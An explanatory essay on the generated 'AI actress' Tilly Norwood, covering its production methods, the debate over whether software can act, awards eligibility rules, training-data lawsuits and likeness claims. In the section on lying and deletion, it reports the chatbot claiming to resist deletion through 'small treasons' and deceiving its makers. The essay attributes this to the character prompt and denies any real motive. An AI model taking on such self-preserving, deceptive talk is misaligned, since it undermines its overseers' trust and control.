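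The comparison fairly describes her own side of the work. But an actor given a director's note can change one word and keep the rest of the performance the same. A video generator given a new prompt usually makes a new take, in which the face or the gesture may change along with the emphasis. Much of the human skill in the sketch therefore lay in describing what was wrong and recognising a good take. As far as Particle6's account shows, nobody played Norwood or recorded her lines.

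Generating the footage also let Van der Velden rewrite the script later than usual. On a normal shoot, the script has to be almost finished before filming, because new lines mean bringing back the cast. She said she could change a line completely during the edit and generate it again. She estimated, without giving a breakdown, that with AI it takes one month instead of three to get a comedy script, and one day instead of three to film it.

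### "Take the Lead": an actor behind the face

Particle6 released the song "Take the Lead" and its video on 10 March 2026, a few days before the Oscars. According to its press release, *AI SUPERSTAR TILLY NORWOOD DROPS DEBUT MUSICAL COMEDY VIDEO* (2026), the company generated the song with Suno, the music generator that Telisha Jones uses for Xania Monet. Particle6 jokes in the release that the character can manage such a difficult song because it doesn't need to breathe.

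Eighteen people worked on the video. Particle6 lists a director, a production designer, a costume designer, a comedy writer, an editor and a "creative prompter", among others. Some of these jobs also exist on ordinary film sets. The costume designer presumably decided what the character would wear without making any physical clothes, and the prompter would then try to get the software to show it.

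One of the 18 was an actor, and Van der Velden played the character through performance capture. Generative tools for this take a video of a person and produce the character making the same movements and expressions. Film studios have used performance capture for more than 20 years, but artists first had to build a detailed three-dimensional model to apply the movements to. Particle6 described its techniques as "only available this year". That may be true of the particular tools, but in October 2024 Runway released a tool that transferred an actor's facial performance to a generated character.

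The video combines human and software work differently from the sketch. A person decided when the character would look up or tilt its head, image software generated the face, and Suno generated the singing. Van der Velden probably mimed to the finished song, as singers usually do in music videos, because the character's lips had to match it.

Her acting also affects whether the character counts as a "synthetic performer" as the 2023 contract defines the term. The contract did not govern a British company's music video, but its definition excludes any character whose role a human performer has been employed to play. Carter's *SAG-AFTRA Strike 2023 Summary of Agreed Terms* also excludes characters made with performance capture by a human performer. On that reading, Tilly Norwood was a synthetic performer in "AI Commissioner" but not in "Take the Lead", although the character had the same name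 and much the same face in both. The contract's own wording is slightly less clear, because Van der Velden runs the company and may not have been employed to play the role.

She said that the technique let her "fully inhabit an AI character" and brought an unknown actor like her closer to the craft. ACTRA's phrase "nothing but lines of code" fits this video less well than the sketch. But according to the release, Particle6 could not have used the new techniques before 2026, so the video can't be evidence that an actor was behind the character when the unions condemned it in 2025.

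### "Talking Tilly": a live conversation

Advanced Television reported that Xicoia promised at its launch that its digital stars would combine human creative oversight with "autonomous AI responsiveness". A year later, Particle6 opened a conversational version of the character, called "Talking Tilly", to the public. Priestley (2026), in *Tilly Norwood finds her voice*, reported that the company called it a live global experiment that would begin on 16 September and run for a few days. Particle6 said the character spoke about 30 languages and remembered earlier conversations.

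Lunt (2026), in *AI “actor” Tilly Norwood says she is “not a threat”*, tried talking to the character online for The Boar, a student newspaper at the University of Warwick. Anyone could talk to it free for two minutes and then had to pay a small fee. The company has also sold the character as a speaker for conferences and other events.

Each time the user speaks in a conversation of this sort, speech recognition turns the sound from the microphone into text, which goes to a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The model also gets images from the user's camera, the conversation so far and a prompt that describes the character. It writes a reply a few letters or a word at a time. A speech generator turns the reply into sound, and another program moves the lips and face on the screen to match. Some newer models take in and produce speech directly, which merges several of these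 steps. Particle6 has described only parts of its own system, including the camera and the prompt.

The whole loop has to take no more than a second or two, or the pause becomes awkward, so the first version goes straight to the user. This is the main difference from the sketch and the song, where people could generate a scene many times and throw away the bad versions.

Edwards (2026) interviewed the character for the Fortune article *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*, using Van der Velden's laptop at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. The software described Edwards's pink shirt and correctly guessed where they were, apparently from the conference logo in the background. Van der Velden said that nobody had told it the location. After it praised her blonde hair, she denied having programmed it to be nice to her and said the compliment came from the context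 and the warm personality she had given it.

That personality is a 15-page prompt, which Van der Velden refined over thousands of attempts. At 500 words a page, it would be about 7,500 words, which a current model can process before every reply. A prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language, although reporters often write that Van der Velden "coded" the character. It changes what a model says without retraining the model. The character probably remembers past chats through software that saves notes from one chat and adds them to the prompt for the next.

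Van der Velden says that the prompt works equally well on any of the major language models. It plausibly works on all of them, since the same text can be given to each, but "equally well" is a stronger claim because models differ in humour, command of languages and what they refuse to discuss. If she is right, Particle6 owns the description of a character, and the ability to hold a conversation comes from whichever company's model it is using.

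Some of the character's apparent perception doesn't come from the camera. CBS News' *Why my interview with AI actor Tilly Norwood creeped me out* reports that within a minute the character could tell the reporter's exact age and where the reporter was from. An accent might reveal where someone is from, but a video image doesn't reveal an exact age. Both facts could have come from a web search of the reporter's name, a briefing before the interview, or a lucky guess.

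### Talk of lying and deletion

The Fortune interview also attracted attention for the character's remarks about deletion and deception. Edwards asked whether it worried about being switched off or deleted. It said that it was "a pile of software", so this would be more like being put to sleep, and that it was far too funny for anyone to delete. When Edwards asked how it would avoid deletion, it said that it had been practising "some very small treasons", such as giving unapproved answers that its makers mistook for a bug. It also called deceiving the people it worked with a "creative interpretation of the truth".

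Van der Velden told Fortune that she had written the character's fondness for "a little lie or a tiny deception" into the prompt, and that the software had not developed it on its own.

Her explanation covers the lying, but she did not say whether the prompt also mentions deletion. The remarks about deletion don't need a separate cause, though. The model had instructions to play a cheeky character who enjoys small deceptions, and Edwards assumed in the second question that this character would try to escape. A screenwriter given the same character notes and question might have written a similar reply.

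The remarks are therefore no evidence that the software wants to survive or has deceived anyone. Evidence of a motive would have to come from its behaviour, such as records showing that it had altered its own files or hidden information to keep running. Particle6 could also easily test whether the prompt's passage about lies produced the remarks, by deleting it and asking Edwards's questions again 50 times. If treasons still came up in the answers, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the prompt or in the underlying model.

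The same caution applies to the character's more agreeable answers. It told Edwards that it felt for people who were scared and that it refused roles that would replace real actors, but Van der Velden makes those decisions.

### What goes wrong in live conversation

The character's best-known failure was switching to Cantonese in the middle of a sentence on *Piers Morgan Uncensored*, a British talk show. It was on the show on Friday 18 September 2026 to promote the film *Misaligned* (The News International, *AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood's interview takes bizarre turn*, 2026). Before the switch, Tom Conti, an actor and fellow guest, asked whether the others in the film were real actors or computer-generated images. The character replied that they were "all digital twins, just like me" in a hybrid production (Alston, *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Starts Speaking Cantonese Mid-Interview*, 2026).

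When Morgan asked why, the character said in English that it had had "a little hiccup" and that its wires sometimes got crossed. Van der Velden instead told Deadline that the character was autonomous and could be a show-off, and said, "I'm guessing she just wanted to show her language skills". The headline of Alston's article in Complex said that Van der Velden had called the switch intentional, which overstates her guess. Euronews' *AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood suffers embarrassing glitch during now-viral interview* (2026) treated it simply as a malfunction.

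A malfunction is the more likely explanation, since an answer in Cantonese was no use to Conti or to an English-speaking audience. A multilingual language model sometimes slips from one language into another, and speech recognition can mistake a noise or an overlapping voice for a different language. Particle6 could check its logs to find the cause. The character's remark about crossed wires isn't good evidence, because the model was producing a plausible reply to Morgan's question and may have had no information about what went wrong.

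The sentence before the switch was in fluent English but contained a mistake that attracted less notice. The software called Tilly Norwood a digital twin, which is a copy of a real person, and by Van der Velden's account the character is not one.

It was also erratic at the Web Summit. It offered to do "a very good read of a person in their grave", and when somebody asked whether it could see them over poor wifi, it answered "Loud and clear!" The demonstration still impressed Edwards, but he thought actors' jobs were safe for now. Another interview, which Particle6 let a journalist conduct without a moderator, had already gone badly by mid-September. Darth Sahara (2026) described it in *ИИ-актриса Тилли Норвуд провалила интервью*, for the Russian technology site iXBT, as a string of evasions, invented compliments and chatbot errors.

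Ζώταλη (2026), in *Tilly Norwood*, reported for HuffPost Greece that the software answered questions in French, Italian and German with ease at its first press conference, but refused when someone asked it to improvise.

Lunt's conversation for The Boar had fewer obvious errors but was dull. The character often repeated sentences, said little of value and restated Lunt's own points. When Lunt brought up British politics, it changed the subject to its managers. It gave thorough answers only about its place in the film industry and its environmental impact, and Lunt concluded that its makers had prepared it for those questions.

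## Whether a generated character can act

Plenty of good actors are dull or evasive in interviews, so the character's poor showing in conversation doesn't tell us whether it can act. SAG-AFTRA's objection would have applied even if the conversation had sparkled, because it concerned what an actor is. Set out in steps, the union's argument is:

1. Acting draws on the performer's own life experience and emotion.
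2. Tilly Norwood has no life experience and no emotion.
3. Therefore Tilly Norwood is not an actor.

The real disagreement is about the first step, since Particle6 hardly disputes the second. The company describes the character's part in the film *Misaligned* as an AI being with "no childhood" and "no lived experience", but with access to everyone else's (Pierrepont, 2026, *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*). *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?* (Hume, 2025) noted that a post on the character's Facebook page mentioned "very real emotions", but the company was writing in the character's voice. Van der Velden's defence of the project has never depended on the software feeling anything.

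### Whether actors need to feel

Denis Diderot, the French philosopher and playwright, argued in *The Paradox of the Actor*, a dialogue he wrote in the 1770s, that the greatest actors do not feel the emotions they show. He thought an actor who relied on real feeling would be superb on the first night and worn out by the third. Great actors are reliably good, so he concluded that they must be reproducing something they worked out beforehand. In Diderot's account, the actor observes people, imagines a model of the character, and rehearses until he can copy its outward signs at will.

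One of Diderot's examples was David Garrick, the English actor, who would put his head between two doors and change his expression from wild joy to despair and back within seconds. Nobody could really feel so many emotions so quickly. Diderot also described a husband and wife who hated each other and played lovers, whispering insults between their lines while the audience applauded.

Many actors do not rely on feeling their characters' emotions. The Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski, whose teaching shaped much of modern screen acting, had students recall their own emotions to bring a part to life, and American Method teachers emphasized this even more. But when the psychologist Elly Konijn surveyed professional actors for *Acting Emotions* (2000), they mostly reported feelings that came from performing, such as concentration and excitement, and less often their characters' grief or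 rage. Feeling the part is one way to act well, but it isn't a requirement, since some SAG-AFTRA members get their effects by technique.

Diderot's argument only partly helps Particle6. His ideal actor is unemotional on stage but studies people constantly and decides what the audience should see. This answers the union's complaint about emotion but not its complaint about life experience. An actor who has never killed anyone can play Macbeth, but he has been ambitious, frightened or ashamed, or has watched people who were. The models behind Norwood, by contrast, were trained on recordings and pictures of people's faces.

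Hume, who works at the University of Melbourne, thinks this difference is decisive. She sees art as an expression of human experience, and argues that a human artist's influences are limited by time and shaped by one person's perspective. She contrasts this with AlphaZero, Google's chess program, which learned by playing millions of games. But the example can also be used against her, because AlphaZero plays chess even though it has never been afraid of losing. A legal move counts whoever makes it, and if acting works the same way, a face that convinces the audience is enough. But acting may be more like an apology, where the words and tears are worth much less without a person who means them.

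I don't think either comparison covers the whole of acting.

 Audiences respond to what they see, as they would to a chess move, but part of their admiration is for somebody having done it.

Filmmakers tend to object on grounds of craft. Jeff Most, a writer, director and producer, told Pierrepont that screen acting "lives in the eyes", because viewers can read the thought behind them, and that a digital actor can't replicate this. The actor and director Sergio Cilli makes comic videos in which he auditions AI actors. Faces swap, glasses come and go, and one character pulls a gun. He told Marie Claire that he doesn't need to sabotage the auditions with faulty prompts. His videos are fair evidence that generated acting was often bad in early 2026, but the tools are improving, and bad performances don't show that a generated character can't act at all.

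### Puppets and drawings

Norwood feels no emotion, but that doesn't mean it can't move an audience. Puppets and drawings feel nothing either, yet they have long made people cry. Gromit, the clay dog in the *Wallace & Gromit* films, has no visible mouth and never speaks, but viewers can tell from the angle of his brow that he is worried.

These examples also have people behind them. An animator decides every stage of Gromit's expression by moving his brow slightly, photographing it and moving it again. A puppeteer can react to another performer in the moment. Mara Wilson told Marie Claire that she had marvelled at the thumbprints in the clay when rewatching *Wallace & Gromit*, because for her the human touch is what makes art worthwhile. Van der Velden's comparison of her work with animation and puppetry depends on how closely her team's work resembles that of animators and puppeteers.

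Norwood is a character, like Gromit or Hamlet, and characters can't act. SAG-AFTRA uses that word for Norwood, and Van der Velden used it herself when she replied to her critics. But Particle6 still uses the label "AI actress" in the title of the character's website. That label confuses a part with the person who plays it.

### Whose performance it is

If there is a performance in Particle6's films, it could belong to the people who write, prompt, select and edit. Van der Velden took roughly this view in the reply that The A.V. Club quoted, where she compared creating the character to "shaping a performance".

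Ordinary film acting gives this view some support, since a screen performance is already partly the work of other people. An editor picks the best reading of each line from several takes and may put a reaction from one scene into another. The Soviet director Lev Kuleshov provided a famous example about a century ago. According to his student Vsevolod Pudovkin, Kuleshov placed the same shot of an actor's almost blank face next to shots of a plate of soup, a dead woman in a coffin and a little girl playing, and viewers praised the actor's thoughtfulness, sorrow and happiness.

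An editor who picks the best of 50 takes hasn't acted the scene, and neither has the director who asked for them. In "AI Commissioner", Van der Velden directed the software with prompts, and it determined the details of expression that an animator would set by hand. Unlike a paintbrush, the software supplied the picture, which is what Hume means when she calls the AI both "the tool and the artist".

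Calling the software an "artist" may be too generous, because it had no purpose of its own in making the sketch. Choosing can also be a serious creative act, as when a photographer takes hundreds of pictures and prints one. The sketch is probably best described as having human authors but no actor. Van der Velden and her colleagues can reasonably claim credit for the comedy and the character, but nobody played Norwood.

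In "Take the Lead", by contrast, Van der Velden supplied the movements and expressions. The union's argument is weak against a performance like this, because the performer has a life and emotions to draw on, even if software has given her another face. But the union is still right that Norwood is not an actor, because Norwood is a part that Van der Velden plays.

The performance on screen is largely the human performer's if the software faithfully copies details such as a raised eyebrow, but less so if it smooths her movement, adds tears or changes the timing. The singing came from Suno, so her claim to the vocal performance is weak however closely the software copied her face. A feature film could combine all these methods, and who did the acting would then vary from scene to scene.

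The live version of the character is the hardest case for anyone who denies that software can act, because a large language model is given a written part and plays it opposite a stranger, with nobody choosing the best take. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that people should think of chatbots as playing characters, partly so that they don't mistake the character's claims about itself for the truth. In that limited sense, the model acts and Norwood is its role. Whether this counts as acting in the way Garrick's work does depends on whether acting is judged by the result or by who produced it.

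### The September 2026 press conference

At its first press conference, on Monday 14 September 2026, the character answered in several languages but refused to improvise. Ζώταλη reported that it also said it wanted to be more than a demonstration of technology and hoped AI performers would one day count as "serious" actors, with their own award categories. In coverage of a virtual press junket that week, Eastern Eye's *Tilly Norwood Makes Journalist Answer Her Questions* (2026) described an interview in which the character questioned the journalist.

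The languages are evidence of what current language models can do, but they are little evidence of acting ability, which an actor who speaks only English may have plenty of and a good interpreter may lack.

The refusal is more interesting because improvisation is a common drama school exercise and a fairly direct test of acting. The performer has to accept a situation, respond to a partner and invent something that suits the character. The software can probably do more than recite. Nobody scripts its answers in live conversation, so it improvises in a weak sense whenever it speaks. When it took questions in Zurich later that month, it said of its critics, "Nobody hated me particularly; they just sort of hated the future." The A.V. Club found the reply condescending, but it is at least a decent line. Particle6 may have prepared the software for that question.

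Language models readily invent dialogue when asked, so inability is not the most likely explanation for the refusal. The character's prompt may include an instruction to avoid open-ended requests from journalists, who might publish a bad result. Or the model may have generated a refusal because it suited the role of a cheeky actress at a press conference. One refusal isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A useful test would have the software play a scene with a human partner and change the circumstances halfway through. It would be repeated several times in front of judges who had also seen human actors do it.

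The refusal also does not show that the character has a will of its own. If the refusal came from the prompt, Particle6 could remove it by editing a sentence.

### A performer who cannot refuse

Wilson objects to Norwood because of that kind of control. She told Marie Claire that she found it "very strange and upsetting" that the first thing somebody made was an image of a young woman whom others could easily manipulate "to do whatever they want". Wilson's parents kept her in children's films to protect her, but by the time she was 12, somebody had edited her face into pornography.

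Hume points out that human actors, unlike Norwood, can set boundaries, and that agents, unions and intimacy coordinators (who plan and supervise sex scenes) help them negotiate what appears on screen. An actress in a US union production has to agree in writing before she performs a nude scene, and she can change her mind before it is filmed. The producer may then have to rewrite or drop the scene, or hire a double. Norwood's owner needs no such agreement, and Hume fears how this will affect the way films and pornography depict women's bodies.

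The character's maker could answer that there is nobody to protect. A scene that would humiliate or injure an actress does nothing to a generated image, so using one might spare a real person unpleasant work. Characters in novels and cartoons can't refuse anything either, and people don't usually object to that. People at Particle6 can also refuse on the character's behalf, and Van der Velden says she has already turned down roles for it. The rules on consent and likeness that her company now calls for would do more to protect real people from misuse than to limit what an owner does with an invented woman.

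This is a good answer to the claim that Norwood is a victim. It is a weaker answer to the concern about losing a check on the producer. An actress on the production has different interests from his, and by refusing a gratuitous or degrading scene she can make him reconsider it. When she succeeds, other women benefit too, including the next actress he asks. If he can use a generated character instead, he needs her agreement less and she has less bargaining power.

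A cartoon also looks like a drawing, whereas viewers may mistake a photorealistic woman for a real one who agreed to the scene. Van der Velden's restraint is a policy that she, or a later owner of the character, could change. Particle6 could replace part of the missing check by publishing limits on how it will use the character, writing them into every licence and giving somebody outside the company a veto. An actor who drives the image through performance capture can still refuse to perform a movement, but the company could hire somebody else to perform it for the same character.

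Wilson's description of Norwood as the first thing somebody made is not literally true, because Norwood shared "AI Commissioner" with other generated characters. Norwood was the one Particle6 chose to promote as a star.

### How awards bodies draw the line

Awards bodies have had to write rules about acting without settling what it is. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced its Oscars rules on 1 May in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). For films released in 2026, only roles that appear in the film's legal billing and are "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" are eligible for acting nominations. The word "demonstrably" means a studio may have to prove this. Screenplays must be human-authored, so a film written with ChatGPT as a partner, as Van der Velden wrote "AI Commissioner", could face questions about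 who wrote what.

Binns and Thomas (2026) emphasise in *Most mainstream films already use AI* that the Academy has not banned AI from the rest of a film. Voters are to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship", according to the rule quoted in Disassociated's *Only films with human actors, writers, will be eligible for Oscar nomination*. The Academy can also ask for more information.

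BAFTA, the British film academy, takes a similar approach. It gives its awards for "outstanding human achievement", regardless of the tools used, and may ask how much of the work people did. Its chair, Sara Putt, discussed the policy with the Financial Times. According to an extract from the newspaper's report in Slashdot's *Bafta To Reward 'Human Creativity' as Film and TV Grapples With AI*, AI-generated avatars are not eligible for leading actor or actress, although other categories allow AI.

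SAG-AFTRA's Actor Awards exclude performances "fully generated by artificial intelligence". A human performance enhanced with AI is still eligible if the performer consented to the enhancements.

The Golden Globes (2026) have the most detailed rules. An acting entry must derive primarily from the credited performer's work, and it is ineligible if AI "replaces or materially determines the performance itself", including the expression, movement or vocal delivery. Screen time alone doesn't determine eligibility. Making an actor look younger may be acceptable if the underlying performance is still the actor's and the actor authorised the change. Entries in every category must disclose any generative AI used in the production.

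All of these bodies require a human performer, so a performance like Norwood's in "AI Commissioner" would be ineligible even in a film that otherwise qualified. None requires the performer to feel anything, which means Diderot's cold actor would be eligible under all of their rules.

A feature-length performance made like "Take the Lead" would be harder to judge. Van der Velden could argue under the Oscars rule that she had demonstrably performed the role, if the film credited her for it. She would probably be ineligible for a Golden Globe, because AI generated the vocal delivery. The Globes also exclude roles in which the actor's face isn't visible, and the audience would see Norwood's face instead of hers. That rule isn't specific to AI, since it also applies to actors who play conventional digital characters.

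Such a film might not qualify for the animation category either. The Globes require animators to create or significantly shape the movement and performances frame by frame, and motion capture alone is not enough. A generated character could therefore count as neither an actor's performance nor an animator's. Van der Velden told Marie Claire that she expects AI to become a third category beside live action and animation, which would fit the character's request for separate awards. None of the four bodies has created an award for AI performers. *Misaligned* is still in development, so they have not yet had to decide where a film starring Norwood belongs.

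## Training data, likeness and ownership

People who call Tilly Norwood stolen mean different things. SAG-AFTRA complained that AI models had learned from performers' work without permission. Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor and Equity member, believed that the character copied her in particular. Lawyers have also asked whether Particle6 can own a character whose face came from a commercial image generator. Answering one of these complaints doesn't settle the others, because a model could learn from pirated films and still generate a face that resembles nobody, and someone using fully licensed software could deliberately copy one actress.

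### What the tools learned from

According to Particle6's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company makes no proprietary tools and works with "existing, third party platforms". In July 2026 Van der Velden acknowledged that she knew only a limited amount about the data behind them. In the Reuters interview that BNN Bloomberg carried, she said people had to accept that the technology had learned from "all of us", and that a strong AI policy was what mattered from now on. She and the union therefore roughly agree about what happened but disagree about what should be done in response.

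In its list of questions, Particle6 answers no to "Aren't you just stealing other people's work?", saying that its projects use "no input from existing intellectual property, copyright or data" without consent and payment. This is consistent with Van der Velden's admission only if "input" means what Particle6's staff put into the software. The company forbids them to upload copyrighted content without consent or to refer to trademarks in prompts. Those rules make deliberate copying less likely, but they don't affect what Google or ByteDance had already used to train a model.

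The models' developers have disclosed little about their training data, and less over time. In its 2022 paper on the first Imagen, Google reported using about 460 million captioned images from its own collections and 400 million from LAION, a public index of pictures on the web. For Imagen 4, the version Particle6 used, Google gave only a general description of the data. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Google had trained Veo 3 on YouTube videos. YouTube confirmed it supplied videos for AI training, but said it used only a subset and respected its agreements with creators and media companies.

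In 2024, 404 Media published a leaked internal Runway spreadsheet that apparently listed thousands of YouTube videos and channels as training material for a video model, including channels belonging to Disney and Netflix. The same year, Suno told a US court that it had trained on essentially all the reasonable-quality music it could reach on the open internet. Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, and ByteDance have not published a list of the works they used.

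YouTube holds an enormous number of trailers, interviews, showreels and film clips, so the union is very probably right that professional performances went into these tools. Outsiders can't tell whose performances were used. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary doesn't have to name individual works.

### Why "composited faces" is the wrong picture

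Mara Wilson assumed that Norwood's makers had combined the faces of living women. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that Whoopi Goldberg joked that the character had Bette Davis's attitude and Humphrey Bogart's lips. Both descriptions suggest a collage, in which the software takes one person's mouth and another's eyes.

An image generator is trained on captioned photographs with noise added. The software predicts the noise in each photograph, then slightly adjusts its internal numbers to improve the next prediction. After hundreds of millions of photographs, those numbers capture regularities, such as how light falls on a cheekbone or which eyebrows tend to go with which hair. An early version of Stable Diffusion, whose makers disclosed more than most, was trained on roughly two billion pictures and fits in a file of about four gigabytes. That is two bytes per picture, less than a computer normally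 uses to record the colour of a single pixel, so the file is too small to store the pictures themselves.

An image generator can reproduce a few of its training pictures almost exactly. For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from each one's caption, and found 109 near-copies. Repetition makes copying more likely, so a star's most reproduced publicity photograph is at much greater risk than an unknown actor's headshot. A generator can also learn to associate a famous name with a face from many different photographs, which is why a name in a prompt can produce a recognisable star.

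Norwood's face is therefore unlikely to be an assembly of identifiable women's features, but the developers may still have needed anyone's permission whose work they trained on. To train on a film, a developer first has to copy it onto its computers, and copyright law regulates copying. A company that photocopied every novel in a library to study sentence length would also have to justify the photocopies, even if its study didn't quote any of them.

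Actors usually cannot authorise the copying of a film, because the studio normally owns the copyright. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), a US appeals court held that an actress had no separate copyright in her five-second performance in a film, even though the producer had tricked her into appearing in it. British performers do have rights over recordings of their performances, but they often transfer them to the producer by contract. A studio could therefore license its whole catalogue for training without asking the cast, unless their contracts said otherwise. SAG-AFTRA's complaint about use "without permission or compensation" is morally fair, but the actors' employers often have the best legal claim.

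### The training cases in late 2026

American AI companies mostly rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Developers argue that a model learns patterns for a new purpose. Copyright owners reply that the model's output floods their market with substitutes and that unlicensed training destroys the market for licences.

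The film case to watch is the suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against the image generator Midjourney over its training and its pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure for handing over the evidence, according to *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), by the litigation tracker PayAuthors. Midjourney must copy all the image and video data behind its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model to storage that the studios' lawyers control. Someone at Midjourney must also declare under penalty of perjury that the company has left nothing out.

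Performers who suspect that a model learned from them have nothing comparable to this order. Midjourney isn't on the list of tools that Particle6 gave for "AI Commissioner", so the data wouldn't directly answer questions about Norwood, but it could show how much film footage a typical generator learns from. Midjourney has also asked the court to dismiss the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, relying on a March Supreme Court ruling about internet service providers. The studios say Midjourney misreads that ruling, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. That argument is about responsibility for what users do, so it won't settle whether the training was lawful.

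The illustrators' suit against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway is more relevant to Particle6, which used Runway's image tool. Sarah Andersen and other artists filed it in January 2023. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge will now hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether he can decide the case without a trial. He has set no trial date. Runway faces another suit, from the car photography company Evox, which alleges that Runway, Stability AI and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 of its pictures (Law360, *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*).

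Neither the studios nor the illustrators have a ruling on fair use yet, so both are watching cases about text. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 an appeals court upheld a finding that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material from Westlaw. That helps copyright owners, but the court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross had also built a competitor to Westlaw, which is a clearer kind of market harm than most film-makers could show.

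A month later, Midjourney and Runway asked to file briefs supporting OpenAI and Microsoft in the suits by authors and news publishers. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) notes that law professors and some AI start-ups took the other side. The two image companies have an interest in the outcome, since a ruling that OpenAI needed permission for books would make it harder for them to argue that they didn't need it for pictures.

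Britain's main case on AI images can't settle the question about training. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court but dropped its training claim during the 2025 trial because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the finished model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge rejected this because the model didn't store Getty's photographs, although she found some trade mark infringement where generated pictures included Getty's watermarks. Getty took the copyright point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

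If Getty wins, companies that distribute models in Britain could be liable for training done abroad. Particle6 faces less risk because it appears to use the models mostly as online services and doesn't distribute them. A win wouldn't give British actors a payment, but it might persuade developers to negotiate licences in which Equity could seek a share.

### The women who recognised themselves

Monroe, then 28, spoke to the broadcaster STV in November 2025. STV News' *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress* quotes her as saying that she "had to sit down" when she first saw the character. A medieval-themed picture on its Instagram account struck her most. She believes that Norwood has her mannerisms as well as her face, though she also said that the "actress changes in every single clip and picture".

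Particle6 said any resemblance was a coincidence. A spokesperson told STV that the company had not used Monroe's "likeness, image, voice, or personal data" in any way and had developed the character from scratch. The denial is specific and, if true, makes a deliberate copy unlikely. But it can only cover what Particle6 knows, and Van der Velden has said the company knows little about the training data.

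The musician Stella Hennen made a milder claim. In October 2025 she posted a TikTok video that showed herself beside Norwood and called the character her doppelganger, which means a lookalike and doesn't by itself imply copying. The video spread widely.

Social media users who looked at Monroe's comparison saw the likeness, but The Laconia Daily Sun reported that they also saw one to Florence Pugh. Each likeness makes the other less convincing as evidence of copying, because at least one is a coincidence unless Particle6 copied both women. A model that has learned what young women in publicity photographs tend to look like will produce faces that resemble many of them, and millions of people then saw this one. Monroe has also acted in several fantasy films, so a medieval costume would make a generated woman look more like her whether or not anyone had used her pictures.

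That makes coincidence the more likely explanation, though it doesn't prove it. Comparing faces in general won't help much, because the character varies so much from picture to picture. More useful evidence would be the prompt for the medieval picture, any photographs uploaded with it, and the rejected versions. If the records contained only a written description and earlier pictures of Norwood, Monroe's suspicion of deliberate copying would be very hard to maintain. Particle6 could settle most of the argument by showing the records to an independent expert.

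Equity has tried to obtain such records through data protection law. Its general secretary, Paul Fleming, planned for tens of thousands of actors to send subject access requests to technology companies and producers, according to Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent*. Such a request obliges an organisation to disclose what personal data it holds about someone and supply a copy, normally within a month. Actors can make one free of charge and without proof of wrongdoing.

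The weakness is that each company answers only for itself. Particle6 could truthfully reply that it held nothing about Monroe even if Google had trained a model on her showreel. She would then have to ask Google, which might say it couldn't find her among millions of unlabelled videos. Many simultaneous requests would still be expensive to process, which gives the union some bargaining power even if the replies are uninformative.

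STV reported that Equity had sought legal advice on Monroe's behalf. No lawsuit by either woman or settlement with Particle6 had become public by early December 2026.

### What they would have to prove

In the United States, a right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It comes from state law, so Monroe would first have to persuade a court that a particular state's law protected her. California's statute applies to anyone who "knowingly" uses another person's likeness on products or in advertising without consent, so an accidental resemblance would not qualify. California judges have also developed a right that covers identity more broadly. It requires the claimant to show that the defendant used her identity to its advantage, without consent, and harmed her.

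The broader right can be violated without copying a photograph. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an appeals court allowed the television presenter Vanna White to sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a game-show board. Viewers knew the robot represented White, though nobody would have mistaken it for her. However, White was famous, and Samsung had plainly intended the reference. Monroe or Hennen would have to show that people recognised her in Norwood and that the resemblance came from her. The prompts and uploaded images would be evidence on the second point. Even then, Particle6 could argue that it had transformed her likeness into a new creative work, a defence that California courts accept in some cases.

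In a Loyola law review article, *Tilly Norwood: Hollywood's Synthetic Starlet*, Sobhanian suggests that actors may sue if their identifiable image or vocal traits appear in training data without consent. That probably goes too far for a face that is no longer recognisable among hundreds of millions of others. Actors have a better case when a company sells a recognisable copy. In 2025 a New York court let two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, continue with likeness claims against Lovo, a company that had allegedly cloned their voices and sold the clones under invented names. They could point to the recordings they had supplied and a product that sounded like them.

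British law has no general image right, so a claimant must rely on another rule. Celebrities mostly use passing off, which stops traders from misleading the public about who is behind a product. The claimant must show that she has goodwill, meaning a reputation that attracts customers, that the defendant falsely suggested a connection with her, and that this damaged her business. The singer Rihanna won a passing off claim against Topshop in 2013 over a T-shirt with her photograph on it, because buyers were likely to think she had approved the shirt. The judge made clear that using her picture was not unlawful in itself.

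Monroe would struggle with each part of that test. She has won awards at small festivals, but she would need evidence that enough of the public knew her. They would also have to believe that she had performed as Norwood or endorsed it, but Particle6 bases its whole promotion on Norwood not being a real person. Cost is another obstacle, since the solicitors' firm gunnercooke points out in *Who Owns Your Face?* that most people can't afford a case like Rihanna's.

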